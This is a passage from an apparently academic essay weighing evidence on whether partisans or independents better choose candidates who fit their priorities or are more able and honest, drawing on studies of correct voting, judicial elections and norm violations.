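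A reader may also suspect that a source is lying. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2018), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, show that bad news about a candidate can then be a good reason to support him more. In their model, a commentator privately learns something about a candidate and can publish it or replace it with a falsehood, but lying puts his reputation at risk. He writes for trusting readers, but some readers know which side he is on and work out why he might have written what he did.

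Suppose a voter thinks a hostile commentator is equally likely to have found something damaging about her candidate or to have found nothing. If he found something, he will publish it, and there is a 10% chance that it will be lurid. If he found nothing, there is a 50% chance that he will invent a lurid story. A lurid story is therefore five times as likely to come from a commentator who found nothing. When she reads one, she should become about 83% sure that he found nothing damaging, up from 50%.

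She can apply the same reasoning to other commentators. If she doesn't know a commentator's aims, but expects him to tell the truth half the time and his lies to be uninformative, she should change her beliefs half as much as a reader who trusts him would. If he wants exactly what she wants, she can believe him. He might still lie, but only to get her to vote as she would if she knew what he knows.

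Trusting one's own side for this reason is only as sound as one's beliefs about who lies. If each party's supporters wrongly expect the other side's commentators to be dishonest, both groups will dismiss good evidence, and their suspicion, though reasonable given what they believe, will affect their votes just as bias would.

Suspicion also fails to explain much of the experimental evidence. Thaler's participants knew that their messages came from a truthful or a lying source that had nothing to do with either party. In Kim's experiment, polite evidence in favour of the health law moved Republicans by 6 points if they had just criticised their own party, but not at all if they had just written about disliking the Democrats. Both groups read the same text, so a difference in the source can't explain why only one responded. Cohen and colleagues argue only that an observer who sees support rise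 after bad news can't conclude from this alone that the voter is irrational. They don't deny that emotion affects political judgement.

### Does bias grow with knowledge?

The claim that partisans judge close candidates better depends on their extra knowledge, so it would be seriously weakened if knowledge made them more biased. Hannon (2022), in *Are knowledgeable voters better voters?*, argues that the voters who know most tend to be the most partisan, and that strong partisan identity corrupts political thinking, so it is not obvious that they make better decisions. He doubts that teaching voters more facts would help, because partisans tend to become more polarised as they learn, and he thinks voters need to become more objective. He also warns that some forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, would give more power to the most dogmatic citizens.

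Ditto and colleagues cite several studies in which people with more knowledge or expertise were more biased. A plausible explanation is that voters who know a lot about politics can more easily find a flaw in an unwelcome report, or remember something that seems to outweigh it. In the experiments Ditto and colleagues pooled, scientific data produced about as much bias as other kinds of information, so people don't necessarily judge better evidence more fairly.

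But a correlation between knowledge and polarisation doesn't show that knowledge causes bias. People who care a lot about a party may both read more and reason less fairly. Well-informed voters may also hold firmer opinions because they better understand how the parties differ. To separate these explanations, researchers have to give some people more knowledge and test whether they become more biased.

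Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025), in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, tested whether knowledge feeds bias in an experiment on gun control with 1,011 American partisans. They gave a randomly chosen group many accurate facts, some supporting each side, and offered small payments for learning them. Participants learned facts of both kinds and their views became more moderate, a change still visible a month later. If knowledge fed bias, we would expect them to have ignored the unwelcome facts or used the welcome ones to argue against them, and to have become more extreme.

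This is better evidence than the correlations Hannon relies on, and it shows that learning doesn't have to make partisans more extreme. But the researchers chose a balanced set of facts and paid people to study it, whereas partisans mostly choose what they read and aren't paid to learn the other side's case. Also, when one side of a question is right, a person can become more moderate by moving away from the truth.

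Other recent work also suggests that facts can change partisans' minds. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes a shift from older studies that cast doubt on whether facts could change political attitudes to newer ones in which people usually move toward the evidence. As its title indicates, this held even for Republicans' beliefs about whether American elections are honest, a subject on which many had strong opinions.

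Bias seems to depend more on attachment to a side than on ability or education. Once Thaler accounted for party preference, people with more education showed about as much bias as people with less. Schwalbe and colleagues found bias at every level of education and among people who did well on a reasoning test. The strongest predictors of bias included extreme views of Trump, one-sided media choices and a belief that one's own side was the objective one. In Redlawsk's campaign, bad news about a favoured candidate had much the same effect on the quality of people's votes regardless of their political sophistication, which he measured by their knowledge, interest and activity. Education and reasoning ability differ from political knowledge, so only Redlawsk's result tests Hannon's concern directly, and his sample was small.

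If attachment is the main cause, Hannon may be right that the best-informed voters are often the most biased, but wrong to expect more information to make them more biased. Their bias would come from strong attachment to one side, and their knowledge partly from interest in politics. Caring about choosing rightly may even reduce bias, since Redlawsk's participants handled bad news better when they expected to have to justify their vote.

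The claim still seems unlikely to hold for the most passionate partisans. In Thaler's experiment, the estimated bias of people with the strongest preferences was more than three times that of people with almost no preference. In Larcinese's British survey, very strong supporters of a party scored only about a third of a standard deviation higher on political knowledge than people with no party. The two studies measured different things in different countries, so we can't use them to weigh bias against knowledge exactly. But they suggest that bias may increase faster than knowledge as partisans become more passionate.

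## Who votes for the candidate that fits their own priorities?

Researchers can count how often partisans and independents choose the right candidate. The count already includes the effects of both knowledge and bias, so researchers don't have to weigh one against the other. In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) proposed a way to do this when the right candidate is the one who fits the voter's own priorities. They defined a correct vote as the one the voter would have cast with full information.

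### How to tell whether a vote was correct

In the laboratory, Lau and Redlawsk let voters judge their own votes, as Redlawsk did in his simulated primary. After seeing full information about two of the candidates, roughly two thirds said they would vote the same way again. This method relies only on the voter's own values, though people who have just made a choice may be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake.

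The method is too slow for national surveys, so for real elections Lau and Redlawsk estimate the correct vote from people's answers to the ANES:

1. They record what the voter wants, using her party identification, her policy positions, the social groups she feels close to, and questions about the candidates' personal qualities and the president's performance.
2. They estimate how much most of these things matter to her from how many of the related questions she answers. A policy counts for nothing if she has no opinion on it, and counts fully if she can also say where each major candidate stands.
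3. They work out where the candidates stand from the average answers of people with above-median political knowledge.
4. They score each candidate on every item, usually from −1 to +1, multiply each score by its importance and add up the results. The candidate with the highest total is the correct choice.

In the experiments, this kind of calculation agreed with voters' own verdicts a little over 74% of the time. It is therefore a rough guide to any one person's correct vote, and some votes it counts as mistakes probably aren't.

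### Partisans score higher

Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk (2008), in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, applied the survey method to the nine elections from 1972 to 2004. On average, 75.1% of voters voted correctly. The share ranged from under 51% in 1980, when John Anderson ran as a third candidate, to just over 85% in 2004.

They then used data on 5,865 voters from the last five of these elections to estimate what makes a correct vote more likely. The table shows the effect of moving each factor from its lowest to its highest value while holding the others constant.

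| Factor | Change in the chance of a correct vote, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Policy difference between the candidates | +24 |
| Strength of party identification | +22 |
| Political knowledge | +20 |
| Caring who wins | +11 |
| Education | +10 |
| A major third candidate | −12 |

The policy difference in the first row is the gap between how much a voter agrees with the Democrat and how much she agrees with the Republican. It is therefore close to the quality gap, δ, when candidates are judged by fit. Voters made more mistakes when this gap was small. But Lau and colleagues did not separately estimate how much partisanship helps in those cases, so their 22-point figure applies to voters in general, not specifically to those facing a close choice.

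Knowledge and partisanship reinforced each other. Going from the least to the most knowledge raised the chance of a correct vote from 27% to 62% among strong partisans, but made almost no difference among people with no party. Both percentages are strangely low compared with the overall average of about 75%, so the size of the increase is more informative than the levels.

Lau and colleagues' explanation is that a party label is a shortcut that people need some knowledge to use well. This fits the laboratory finding that party cues generally help sophisticated voters but mislead novices. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2001) reported this pattern for five shortcuts taken together, including endorsements and opinion polls.

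Knowledge also matters outside the United States. *Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* (2013) covers 69 elections and reports that politically sophisticated, experienced and motivated voters were more likely to choose correctly. Features of the election, such as the number of parties running, mattered even more.

### Does the measure flatter partisans?

These results seem to favour partisans strongly, but party identification is one of the items in the score, and Lau and colleagues always give it full weight. A strong Democrat's attachment adds 1 to the Democratic candidate's total and subtracts 1 from the Republican's, so the Democratic candidate starts 2 points ahead.

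Suppose that, party identification aside, a voter's beliefs favour the Republican by 1.5 points. If she is an independent and votes for the Democrat, Lau and colleagues would count her vote as a mistake. They would count the same vote as correct for a strong Democrat with the same views, because her party identification puts the Democrat ahead by half a point.

The problem is worst in close choices. When everything else nearly balances, party identification determines which candidate counts as correct, so a partisan who votes the party line is correct by definition. The method therefore can't detect when loyalty leads a partisan to choose the slightly worse candidate, which is the mistake that matters most here.

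Party may be a legitimate priority. A voter may want her party to control appointments, as Stanley Fish argued, or simply want it to win. If so, party belongs in the score, but then the finding that strong partisans vote correctly means little more than that they vote for their party.

Removing party identification would only partly solve the problem, because partisans may also get their policy positions from their party. Leeper and Slothuus (2014), in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation*, say that parties clearly shape citizens' opinions but that researchers still lack a systematic account of when and how. Levendusky's evidence supports this, since people whose party and position conflicted changed the position more often than the party. If a voter adopts her party's view on taxes and then votes for its candidate, her vote fits her priorities only because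 the party supplied both the view and the candidate.

This could also explain why knowledge seemed to help only partisans. A partisan has to know her party's positions before she can adopt them, so the more she knows, the better her opinions match her vote, whether or not she has judged the candidates well. Knowledge wouldn't improve an independent's match in this way, because she has no party whose positions she could adopt.

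Party loyalty has also risen since the last election Lau and colleagues studied. Yang cites figures showing that Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton each had the support of 89% of their party's supporters and leaners in 2016. In 2020, Trump had 92% and Joe Biden 94%. Some of this rise may reflect better choices, since larger differences between the candidates make it easier to tell which one fits a voter's priorities. But any score that includes party will rise with loyalty even if voters' judgement hasn't improved.

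### Voters midway between the candidates

Stephen Jessee's work avoids the most direct form of this problem because he judges votes by policy alone. The best data on close choices come from his second study, *Partisan Bias, Political Information and Spatial Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*. In late October 2008, he asked 2,000 voters whether they agreed with ten policy statements, such as that the United States should begin withdrawing troops from Iraq. Barack Obama and John McCain had taken public positions on all ten, so Jessee could place voters and candidates on the same left-right scale. He put Obama at −0.25 and McCain at +0.25, which makes zero the midpoint between them. He then estimated how each voter's choice depended on her position and her party:

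chance of voting for McCain = Φ(party bias + policy weight × position)

The policy weight is how strongly a voter's policy position affects her vote. A large weight corresponds to low noise in the earlier model. Jessee counted leaners as partisans, so his independents are pure independents.

A voter at the midpoint is equally close to both candidates. Independents there had a 47% chance of voting for McCain, which is indistinguishable from an even split. For Democrats the chance was 13%, and for Republicans it was 88%.

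The test is how people vote when they stand slightly to one side of the midpoint between the candidates, since nobody exactly at the midpoint can choose wrongly on policy. Jessee's estimates imply the following shares voting for the closer candidate when voters' distance from the midpoint is a tenth of the distance between the candidates, with half of the voters on each side. Low and high information mean one standard deviation below and above the average on a short political quiz.

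| Voters near the midpoint | Low information | Average | High information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independents | 55.8% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| Democrats | 51.8% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Republicans | 53.0% | 53.8% | 54.4% |

Among voters with average information, independents beat a coin toss by more than twice as much as partisans do. Well-informed Democrats do about as well as poorly informed independents, and well-informed Republicans do slightly worse. By this standard, knowledge improves partisans' close choices, but hardly ever enough to make up for their bias. The estimates are imprecise, especially for independents, who made up less than 12% of the sample. Still, they don't support the idea that partisans are better at close choices.

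They also suggest that knowledge helps independents about as much as it helps partisans, whereas Lau and colleagues found that it hardly helped independents. We would expect this difference if part of the partisans' gain in the earlier study came from including party in the score.

Measured in policy distance, better-informed Democrats had less bias as well as less noise, which is more favourable to them than a model in which bias stays fixed. A Democrat with average information would have to stand 0.32 to the right of the midpoint, further right than McCain, to be as likely to vote for him as for Obama. A well-informed Democrat would have to stand only 0.19 to the right. Republicans show the same pattern, but more weakly.

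Most partisans are also not near the midpoint between the candidates. A Democrat with average information whose position matches Obama's has a 97% chance of voting for him, compared with 87% for an independent with the same position. Her bias pushes her toward the candidate who already suits her. Partisans as a group can therefore vote for the closer candidate more often than independents do, even though partisans who face a close choice do worse.

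Jessee's method places people on a single scale that doesn't account for which issues matter most to them. A Democrat who agrees with McCain on most subjects but cares above all about keeping abortion legal may be right to vote for Obama, but the method would make her look biased. Jessee also warns that some people may have called themselves Democrats or Republicans because they had already chosen that party's candidate, which would exaggerate the effect of party. And even if independents' average bias is near zero, individual independents could have hidden leanings toward either party that cancel out. That wouldn't change the shares in the table, which depend only on how people voted.

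Experiments with invented candidates also suggest that party matters most when little else separates the candidates. *The Limits of Partisan Loyalty* (2021) describes experiments in which party dominated people's choices when the election centred on issues they cared little about. Party loyalty was strong, but it had limits when candidates departed from the party line on important issues.

### When more reading doesn't help

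Partisans can overcome their bias in close contests only if they gain a lot from the evidence they collect. Redlawsk and Lau (2005), in *Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice*, tested whether people who search more thoroughly choose better. They combined four simulated campaigns, with 595 voters in the primaries and 489 in the general elections, and sorted participants by how much they read and how evenly they compared the candidates. They judged each vote by the calculated measure, adapted to what the participant had chosen to look at.

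In the general election, voters who read a lot and looked for the same facts about every candidate did no better than the baseline group, people who read a moderate amount, 55% of whom voted correctly. Economists would expect these thorough voters to choose best. People who read less did better than the baseline, whether or not they compared the candidates evenly.

Political expertise made some difference. Among people who searched thoroughly, experts scored about 4 points above the baseline and novices about 10 points below it. Pierce (2015), in *Why the views of 'political experts' may be just as biased*, says that thorough search made experts less likely to choose the candidate who matched their preferences. The 2005 figures don't show that, but they show only a very small gain for experts who read a great deal.

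Redlawsk and Lau think thorough voters took in more than they could handle. The general election campaign lasted only about 12 minutes, and headings disappeared from the screen whether or not voters had read them. Lau and colleagues found a possible real-world parallel in the states with the most propositions on the ballot, where the best-educated voters were 45% less likely to vote correctly for president than the least educated. They are cautious about the findings on propositions because these depended on exactly how they measured distraction.

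Another possibility is that thorough voters faced a stricter test, since someone who looks at twenty facts about each candidate has more considerations to satisfy than someone who looks at two. Redlawsk and Lau checked this by scoring everyone on all the available information. Thorough voters then beat the baseline in the general election, but by only about half as much as the others did, and in the primary they did even worse than under the original scoring. Raising the amount of reading that counted as thorough didn't change the conclusion.

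The order in which people read seemed to matter. Thorough voters chose better when they compared the candidates on one subject at a time than when they read about one candidate and then another. Comparing the candidates directly may make small differences easier to notice.

Pierce suggests instead that experts use information to justify preferences they already have. This is plausible for partisans, but it doesn't fit these results well. Someone looking for justification would probably read much more about one candidate than the other, and the people who did badly had compared the candidates evenly. People who learned the candidates' parties early and read a lot, but unevenly, did well in the general election. In two-candidate primaries, where both candidates belonged to the same party, people who searched this way were right only 49% of the time, so their success in the general election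 seems to have come from the party label and not from their reading.

Redlawsk and Lau didn't randomly assign voters to search thoroughly, so the thorough voters may have differed in ways their controls missed. But if overload was the cause, the bias and noise model makes partisans look like better judges than they are. It assumes that each additional piece of evidence reduces noise, but when a voter can't keep track of what she has read, more evidence may leave noise unchanged or even increase it.

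People also don't seem to compare candidates more carefully when the choice is close. In one experiment, 52% of participants compared the general election candidates evenly when the two had clearly different ideologies, but only 37% did so when their ideologies were similar. The difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that voters simplify difficult comparisons, while the claim about partisans depends on them working harder.

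### Partisans who criticise their own party

Some partisans may have the knowledge that comes with attachment to a party but less of the bias. In *The Ambivalent Partisan*, Lavine, Johnston and Steenbergen (2012) argue that people who identify with a party but are critical of it make the best political judgements. Lavine explains in a Monkey Cage interview, *Ambivalent Partisans* (2010), that partisans become ambivalent when their loyalty conflicts with their recent opinions of the parties. They may think their own party has governed badly, or that the other has governed well.

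The researchers measure ambivalence by counting, or rating the strength of, a partisan's negative thoughts about her own party and positive thoughts about the other one. Between a third and half of the electorate has at least one such thought. That share rises and falls with events. Many Democrats were ambivalent in 1952 because they liked Dwight Eisenhower, and many Republicans were in 1974 because of Watergate. Ambivalence is different from weak attachment to a party, so a strong partisan can be ambivalent.

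Lavine and his co-authors found that ambivalent partisans judge the economy more by actual conditions and less by which party is in power. They also perceive senators' voting records more accurately and give issues more weight when they vote. Loyal partisans rely mainly on party, even when it gives them no information about the question.

This is good evidence that ambivalent partisans are less biased than loyal ones. *The Ambivalent Partisan* also argues that they judge better than people with no party. It presents critical loyalty as a way to avoid both apathy and bias, on the grounds that people need some attachment to a party before they will engage with politics critically. But the findings Lavine describes in the interview compare ambivalent partisans only with loyal ones, so they don't show how ambivalent partisans compare with people who have no party. Jessee's independents, who voted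 on policy with little or no bias, are a reason to doubt the book's claim.

Ambivalent voters also need knowledge to choose the candidate who fits their priorities. In *Ambivalence, Information, and Electoral Choice* (2005), Scott Basinger and Lavine studied U.S. House elections from 1990 to 2000 and found that ambivalent voters, about 30% of the electorate, relied less on party. In Basinger and Lavine's account, the well-informed among them rely on ideology instead, while the less informed rely on the state of the economy, which is easier to judge but a less reliable guide.

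Robison (2021), in *What's the Value of Partisan Loyalty?*, tested whether ambivalent partisans vote correctly more often than loyal partisans, using ANES data from 1972 to 2004 and a separate survey from 2008. He found that they generally do so less often. He concludes that people who reason in their party's favour can still choose at least as well as people who reason more systematically.

That is a serious challenge to Lavine and colleagues, but it has two possible explanations that don't involve worse judgement. If the score includes party identification, voting for one's own party raises it, and loyal partisans do so more reliably. Ambivalent partisans also tend to face closer choices. A Republican who admires the Democratic candidate and distrusts her own is more likely to make a mistake than one whose reasons all favour the same candidate. To find out who judges better, researchers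 would have to compare loyal and ambivalent partisans for whom the candidates were equally far apart on everything except party.

Ambivalence may not make people open to the other party for long. *Competing Motives in a Polarized Electorate* (2018) describes partisans who were unhappy with their own party but seemed to justify staying in it by reporting even more negative feelings about the other one. Such a partisan may see her own candidate's faults accurately and still vote for him because she has come to believe his opponent is worse.

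## Who notices which candidate is more able or honest?

A partisan who always votes for her party may be choosing correctly by her own priorities. But if we judge her vote by valence, meaning qualities such as ability and honesty, she chooses wrongly whenever the other party nominates the more able or honest candidate, whatever she thinks about taxes or abortion.

To test whether voters notice which candidate is more able, researchers need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on party. American elections for judges provide one, because lawyers rate the candidates.

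### Elections for judges

Lim and Snyder (2014), in *Elections and the Quality of Public Officials*, collected results of judicial elections in 39 states, mostly from 1990 to 2010. Most of the judges worked in trial courts, where they keep order and sentence offenders but make little policy. For 24 states, Lim and Snyder also had ratings from state commissions or bar associations, which ask lawyers about each candidate's integrity, knowledge of the law, diligence and manner in court. They reduced each rating to qualified or unqualified, and found that it had little connection with the candidate's party.

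In some states, each party chooses its candidate in a primary, and the general election ballot shows the candidates' parties. Other states hold nonpartisan elections, with no parties on the ballot. The table shows how many percentage points a qualified candidate gained from facing an unqualified opponent instead of a qualified one.

| Election | Gain in vote share | Gain in chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
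| Partisan general election, Illinois | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Partisan general election, Texas | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Partisan primary, Illinois | 9.5 | 30.0 |
| Partisan primary, Texas | 10.5 | 24.4 |
| Nonpartisan elections, five other states | 7.2 to 16.3 | 29.7 to 47.4 |

In the partisan general elections, being qualified raises a candidate's chance of winning by too little to distinguish from zero. Assuming each candidate is equally likely to be the qualified one, the average voter chose the qualified candidate about 60% of the time in the primaries, but only 51% of the time in Illinois's general elections and 52% in Texas's. In New York City, where most voters are Democrats, the bar association declined to approve nine Democratic candidates between 1999 and 2010, and all nine won.

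One possible explanation is that states with party labels on the ballot have more partisan voters. Lim and Snyder checked this with ANES data and found no significant difference. They also compared two kinds of election in Illinois, where judges first win office under a party label and later keep it through a yes-or-no vote without one. In the elections with party labels, the correlation between a precinct's support for the Democratic candidate and its usual Democratic vote was 0.91. In the yes-or-no votes, the correlation between the "yes" vote and the usual Democratic vote was 0.37 for Democratic judges and 0.28 for Republican judges, so even Republican judges tended to do better in more Democratic precincts.

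*Partisan Elections and Partisan Voting* (Reece and Thompson 2026) has stronger evidence about the labels themselves. North Carolina and Ohio added party labels to judicial races that had lacked them, while other statewide offices had labels throughout. Relative to those offices, the change increased partisan voting for judges by about as much as partisan voting has grown nationally since the early 1970s. A candidate's party had been easy to find even without the label. Every newspaper article about an Ohio judicial race since 2010 mentioned it. Voters who don't look up a candidate's party seem unlikely to look up her bar association rating.

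The labels also brought in new voters. About 20% of people who voted for president or governor voted for judges only when the ballot showed the candidates' parties. If all these extra voters ignored quality, its effect would fall only from about 10 points to 8. Most of the drop to 1 or 2 points would have to come from people who would have voted for judges anyway.

Voters who reject a better-qualified judicial candidate from the other party cannot easily defend that choice on policy grounds. Lim and Snyder compared criminal sentences in counties with more and fewer Democratic judges and found only small and inconsistent differences. In Texas, sentences for violent crime were, if anything, slightly harsher in counties with more Democratic judges. A Republican who rejects a better-qualified Democrat for a trial court therefore gains little in policy.

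### Partisans choosing within their own party

The primary results are the best evidence in partisans' favour. Only about 20 to 25% of adults usually vote in primaries, and most of these voters are presumably committed to the party. In primaries, where party loyalty couldn't settle the choice because both candidates belonged to the same party, voters responded to quality at least five times as strongly as in general elections.

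In some places, nearly all the unqualified judicial candidates who lost did so in the primary. In the Pennsylvania counties that contain Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, 96 unqualified candidates entered Democratic primaries and only 17 won a nomination. All but one of the rated Democratic nominees then won the general election, including almost all of the unqualified ones.

These results could occur even if most partisans know little about judges. Lim and Snyder estimate that only 10 to 20% of people who vote in judicial elections consider quality. Some of them may have seen a headline about a bad rating and remembered only a poor impression of the judge. A bad rating can also encourage an opponent to campaign harder, which spreads the news further. Party leaders may help by endorsing or funding the better candidate, in which case some primary voters are following their leaders' judgement.

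The results also don't show that partisans notice quality better than independents do. Quality had a similar effect in nonpartisan elections, where people of every party and none can vote. But most of those voters are partisans too, so we can't learn much about independents by comparing the two kinds of election. The comparison does suggest that the same sort of people judge candidates much better when they can't simply vote for their party.

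The model of bias and noise gives a rough estimate of the damage a party label does. If unbiased voters are right 60% of the time, the quality gap is only about a quarter of the size of their noise. A gap that lawyers consider large is therefore small for voters, and the formula for close contests applies. If the label adds bias and changes nothing else, the fall in Texas from 10.5 points to 2.1 implies a bias of about 1.8 times the noise. An unbiased independent could then match the average Texan's accuracy with one twenty-fifth of the evidence. This estimate of the bias is probably too high, because people who see a label may also stop looking for other information, which would increase their noise.

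### Finer measures of quality

A yes-or-no rating gives an outstanding judge and a barely adequate one the same score. Lim and Snyder's results therefore mostly concern choices between candidates whom lawyers could easily tell apart.

The political scientist Kevin DeLuca uses newspaper endorsements to measure the quality of candidates for other offices, adjusting for each paper's usual party preference. This method can detect smaller gaps in quality because an editorial board still has to choose when both candidates are qualified. A candidate endorsed by both conservative and liberal papers is probably clearly better than her opponent, while a split suggests that the two are close. But Knight and Chiang found that surprising endorsements also persuade some readers, so a candidate with many endorsements may do well partly because of them.

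David Broockman and Joshua Kalla report in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* that during the 2020 presidential campaign, information about Joe Biden changed voters' minds more than information about Donald Trump did. Voters already knew a great deal about Trump. By the same reasoning, a partisan who has followed both candidates for months may barely respond to a new report, even if she is not resisting it. New information should matter most in obscure contests, such as judicial elections, where hardly anyone knows much at the start.

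### Candidates who break democratic rules

Honesty is harder to rate than competence, so researchers usually invent candidates and give some of them a fault. Several have made the fault a violation of democratic rules, assuming that nearly all voters want politicians to respect those rules.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, ran one such experiment in 2018. Nearly 1,000 people, 17% of them pure independents, chose between pairs of candidates described by eight characteristics. According to the University of Rochester, Democrats and Republicans were each about 19 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party than one from the other. Party had a larger effect than any policy or violation.

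Partisans still reacted to some violations. The University of Michigan's *New survey shows bipartisan support for independent investigations* (2018) reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents were all less willing to support a candidate who would undermine independent investigations. According to the University of Rochester, backing a law that requires voters to show identification raised a candidate's support by 17 points among Republicans and 8 among independents, but lowered it among Democrats. Because the groups disagreed about whether this position was a fault, they were judging how well the candidate matched their own views, so this part of the experiment cannot show who notices dishonesty.

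Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, avoided most of this problem by first asking participants which practices were undemocratic. The vast majority recognised the violations later used in the experiment, such as ignoring court rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The 1,691 participants then repeatedly chose between two candidates for a state legislature, whose party, policies, experience and other details were assigned at random. A violation lowered a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 percentage points, from 50% to 38.3%. In contests with combinations of party and policy typical of real elections, the loss was only 3.5 points.

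When the candidates came from different parties and neither had broken the rules, 63.1% of participants chose their own party's candidate. This fell to 54.8% when that candidate had broken the rules, so 45.2% chose the opponent who had respected them. When the other party's candidate was the violator, his support fell from 37% to 24.4%, so 75.6% chose the candidate who had respected the rules. If each party is equally likely to nominate the violator, participants choose the candidate who respected the rules 60.4% of the time on average.

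Whether people chose the candidate who respected the rules depended on how attached they were to a party. Most pure independents and leaners chose him, whichever party he came from. When the candidate who broke the rules was from their own party, people who identified weakly with it split about evenly, and most strong partisans still voted for him.

This is a serious weakness in strong partisans, but the experiment removes their main advantage. Everyone in it learned of the violation, whereas in a real campaign many people would never hear of it. Suppose that learning of a violation makes an independent 12 points more likely to choose the honest candidate and a strong partisan 6 points more likely. If the partisan were more than twice as likely to learn of it, the violation would still increase her chance of choosing the honest candidate by more, on average, than the independent's.

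Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for Congress. On the eve of the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who had been questioning him about health care. The state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. Many people had already voted by post before the assault, so Graham and Svolik could compare the shift in their votes since 2016 with the shift among people who voted on election day. Voters punished Gianforte by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts. In heavily partisan precincts, they stayed loyal to their party, although almost everyone who voted that day had probably heard the news. Gianforte won the election by 50.2% to 44.1%.

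### Loyalty in contests without a rival party

Graham and Svolik's experiment also included contests between two candidates of the same party. Candidates lost 13.3 points for a violation in these contests, compared with 10.4 when the candidates came from different parties. But the party's supporters punished its violators less than outsiders did, even though their party was certain to win.

That seems to conflict with the judicial primaries, in which partisans rejected many bad candidates from their own side. The results probably differ because most of the violations helped the candidate's party, while an incompetent judge helps neither party. For instance, one candidate supported a redistricting plan that would give their party extra seats despite a fall in the polls. Partisans may judge faults more fairly when their party gains nothing from them, as is usually the case with ordinary incompetence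 and private dishonesty. Participants punished extramarital affairs and underpayment of taxes more than any of the violations.

A voter may see her own candidate's fault clearly and still vote for him. *Why Don't Partisans Sanction Electoral Malpractice* reports experiments with 2,500 people in Mexico and 2,500 in Denmark. Partisans in both countries judged malpractice by their own party the same way they judged it by other parties. They stayed with their party because they rated the alternatives so much lower. Judging partisans by their votes can therefore make them seem worse at noticing dishonesty than they are.

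Vote choices can also make independents look more principled than they are. In a survey on candidates who break norms, Gallup found that pure independents were less willing than partisans to vote for such candidates, but warned against concluding that they cared more about the norms. A partisan who rejects her party's candidate gives up something she wants, while an independent gives up very little and was less likely to vote for either party's candidate in the first place.

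### Impartial or uninterested?

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people what they think of an act instead of how they would vote. *Mine is a likable rogue, yours is a degenerate criminal* (Claassen and Ensley, 2017) uses a 2010 survey of 1,000 Americans. Some respondents read that a campaign had stolen its opponent's yard signs. Others read about automated phone calls that gave the opponent's likely supporters false information about when the polls were open. The researchers randomly varied which party's campaign was responsible, then asked how serious such acts were and whether they could be justified.

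Partisans judged campaign tricks more harshly when the other party was guilty. Independents judged the tricks about as harshly as partisans judged those of their own side. Claassen and Ensley treat independents as the neutral standard and conclude that partisans overreact to the rival party more than they excuse their own.

Rimtailing's *Index Political Independents as Uninterested* (2025), a blog post, describes similar research by three researchers at Kent State University, where Claassen and Ensley both worked, and the University of Michigan. Participants read about attempts to manipulate elections. The researchers told some participants that Democrats were responsible and others that Republicans were. Independents were more impartial than partisans, but less likely than Democrats or Republicans to object. The post suggests that independents may be uninterested in politics, which would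 make them poor at protecting fair elections despite their impartiality.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose that 60% of independents call a trick serious whichever party is guilty, while 60% of partisans do when their own party is guilty and 80% do when the other party is. On average, 70% of partisans then call a trick serious, a larger share than among independents, even though partisans are no stricter with their own party than independents are. These figures are only an illustration, since the post gives none.

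But whether the findings favor independents depends on how serious the trick was. If 60% is the right level of concern, independents are right and partisans overreact to their opponents. If 80% is right, independents fail to object to misconduct by either party, while partisans fail to object only to misconduct by their own.

Impartiality and attention are therefore separate qualities. Someone who never objects to anything treats both parties the same. In the model, she has no bias but so much noise that she cannot tell an honest candidate from a dishonest one. To find out whether independents pay attention, researchers would have to check whether they object more to serious offences than to trivial ones. Claassen and Ensley expected people to consider the phone calls much worse than the stolen signs, since misleading people about when to vote damages an election more. They found no appreciable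 difference, so participants in general seem to have been poor at telling a serious trick from a minor one.

An independent who doesn't care about either party's misconduct has a poor chance of choosing the more honest candidate. A partisan who is outraged only by the other side's misconduct will choose correctly whenever the other side's candidate is the dishonest one. Such outrage does some good because it brings back partisans who were about to vote for the other party. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, about a third of participants who would otherwise have voted for the other party's candidate abandoned him when he broke the rules.

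### Moderates, and judges with no side to defend

Voters with moderate opinions may respond more to candidate quality than either committed partisans or uninterested independents do. In *Moderates* (2023), Anthony Fowler and colleagues separated people with consistently centrist views from those who look moderate because they pay little attention or hold a mix of opinions that doesn't fit a left-right scale. They found that a large share of Americans are genuine centrists. In House elections, moderates responded more to candidates' experience and incumbency than consistent liberals and conservatives did.

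Experience is only a rough sign of ability, and moderates are not the same as independents, since many belong to a party. Moderates may also respond more to a difference between candidates without being more likely to notice it, because a weak preference is easier to overturn. Graham and Svolik found this pattern, with candidates who violated democratic principles losing the most support among people who would otherwise have narrowly favoured them.

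People who favour neither side can still make other mistakes. In *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz (2012) designed a game without parties or policies. Participants received a series of payments from an "allocator", which stood in for a politician in office, and then decided whether to keep or replace it. They earned more if they judged it well, and the researchers told them to weigh all its payments equally. Participants still gave too much weight to recent payments when they learned late that a vote was coming. The result of an unrelated lottery also affected their decisions, and a message that emphasised recent performance could sway them.

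An independent who judges a government by the economy could make the same mistakes. Sides found that pure independents respond strongly to income growth, but some of that growth is luck, and voters may remember only the latest part of it. These errors matter most when performance is close to average. Players would keep a very good allocator and replace a very bad one despite them, but a lottery could easily decide whether they kept a mediocre one. The game is therefore better evidence about close choices than most experiments with invented candidates, and it is a reason to doubt that unattached voters make only random errors. It did not compare them with partisans, who may make the same mistakes in addition to their own.

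### Small faults and tight races

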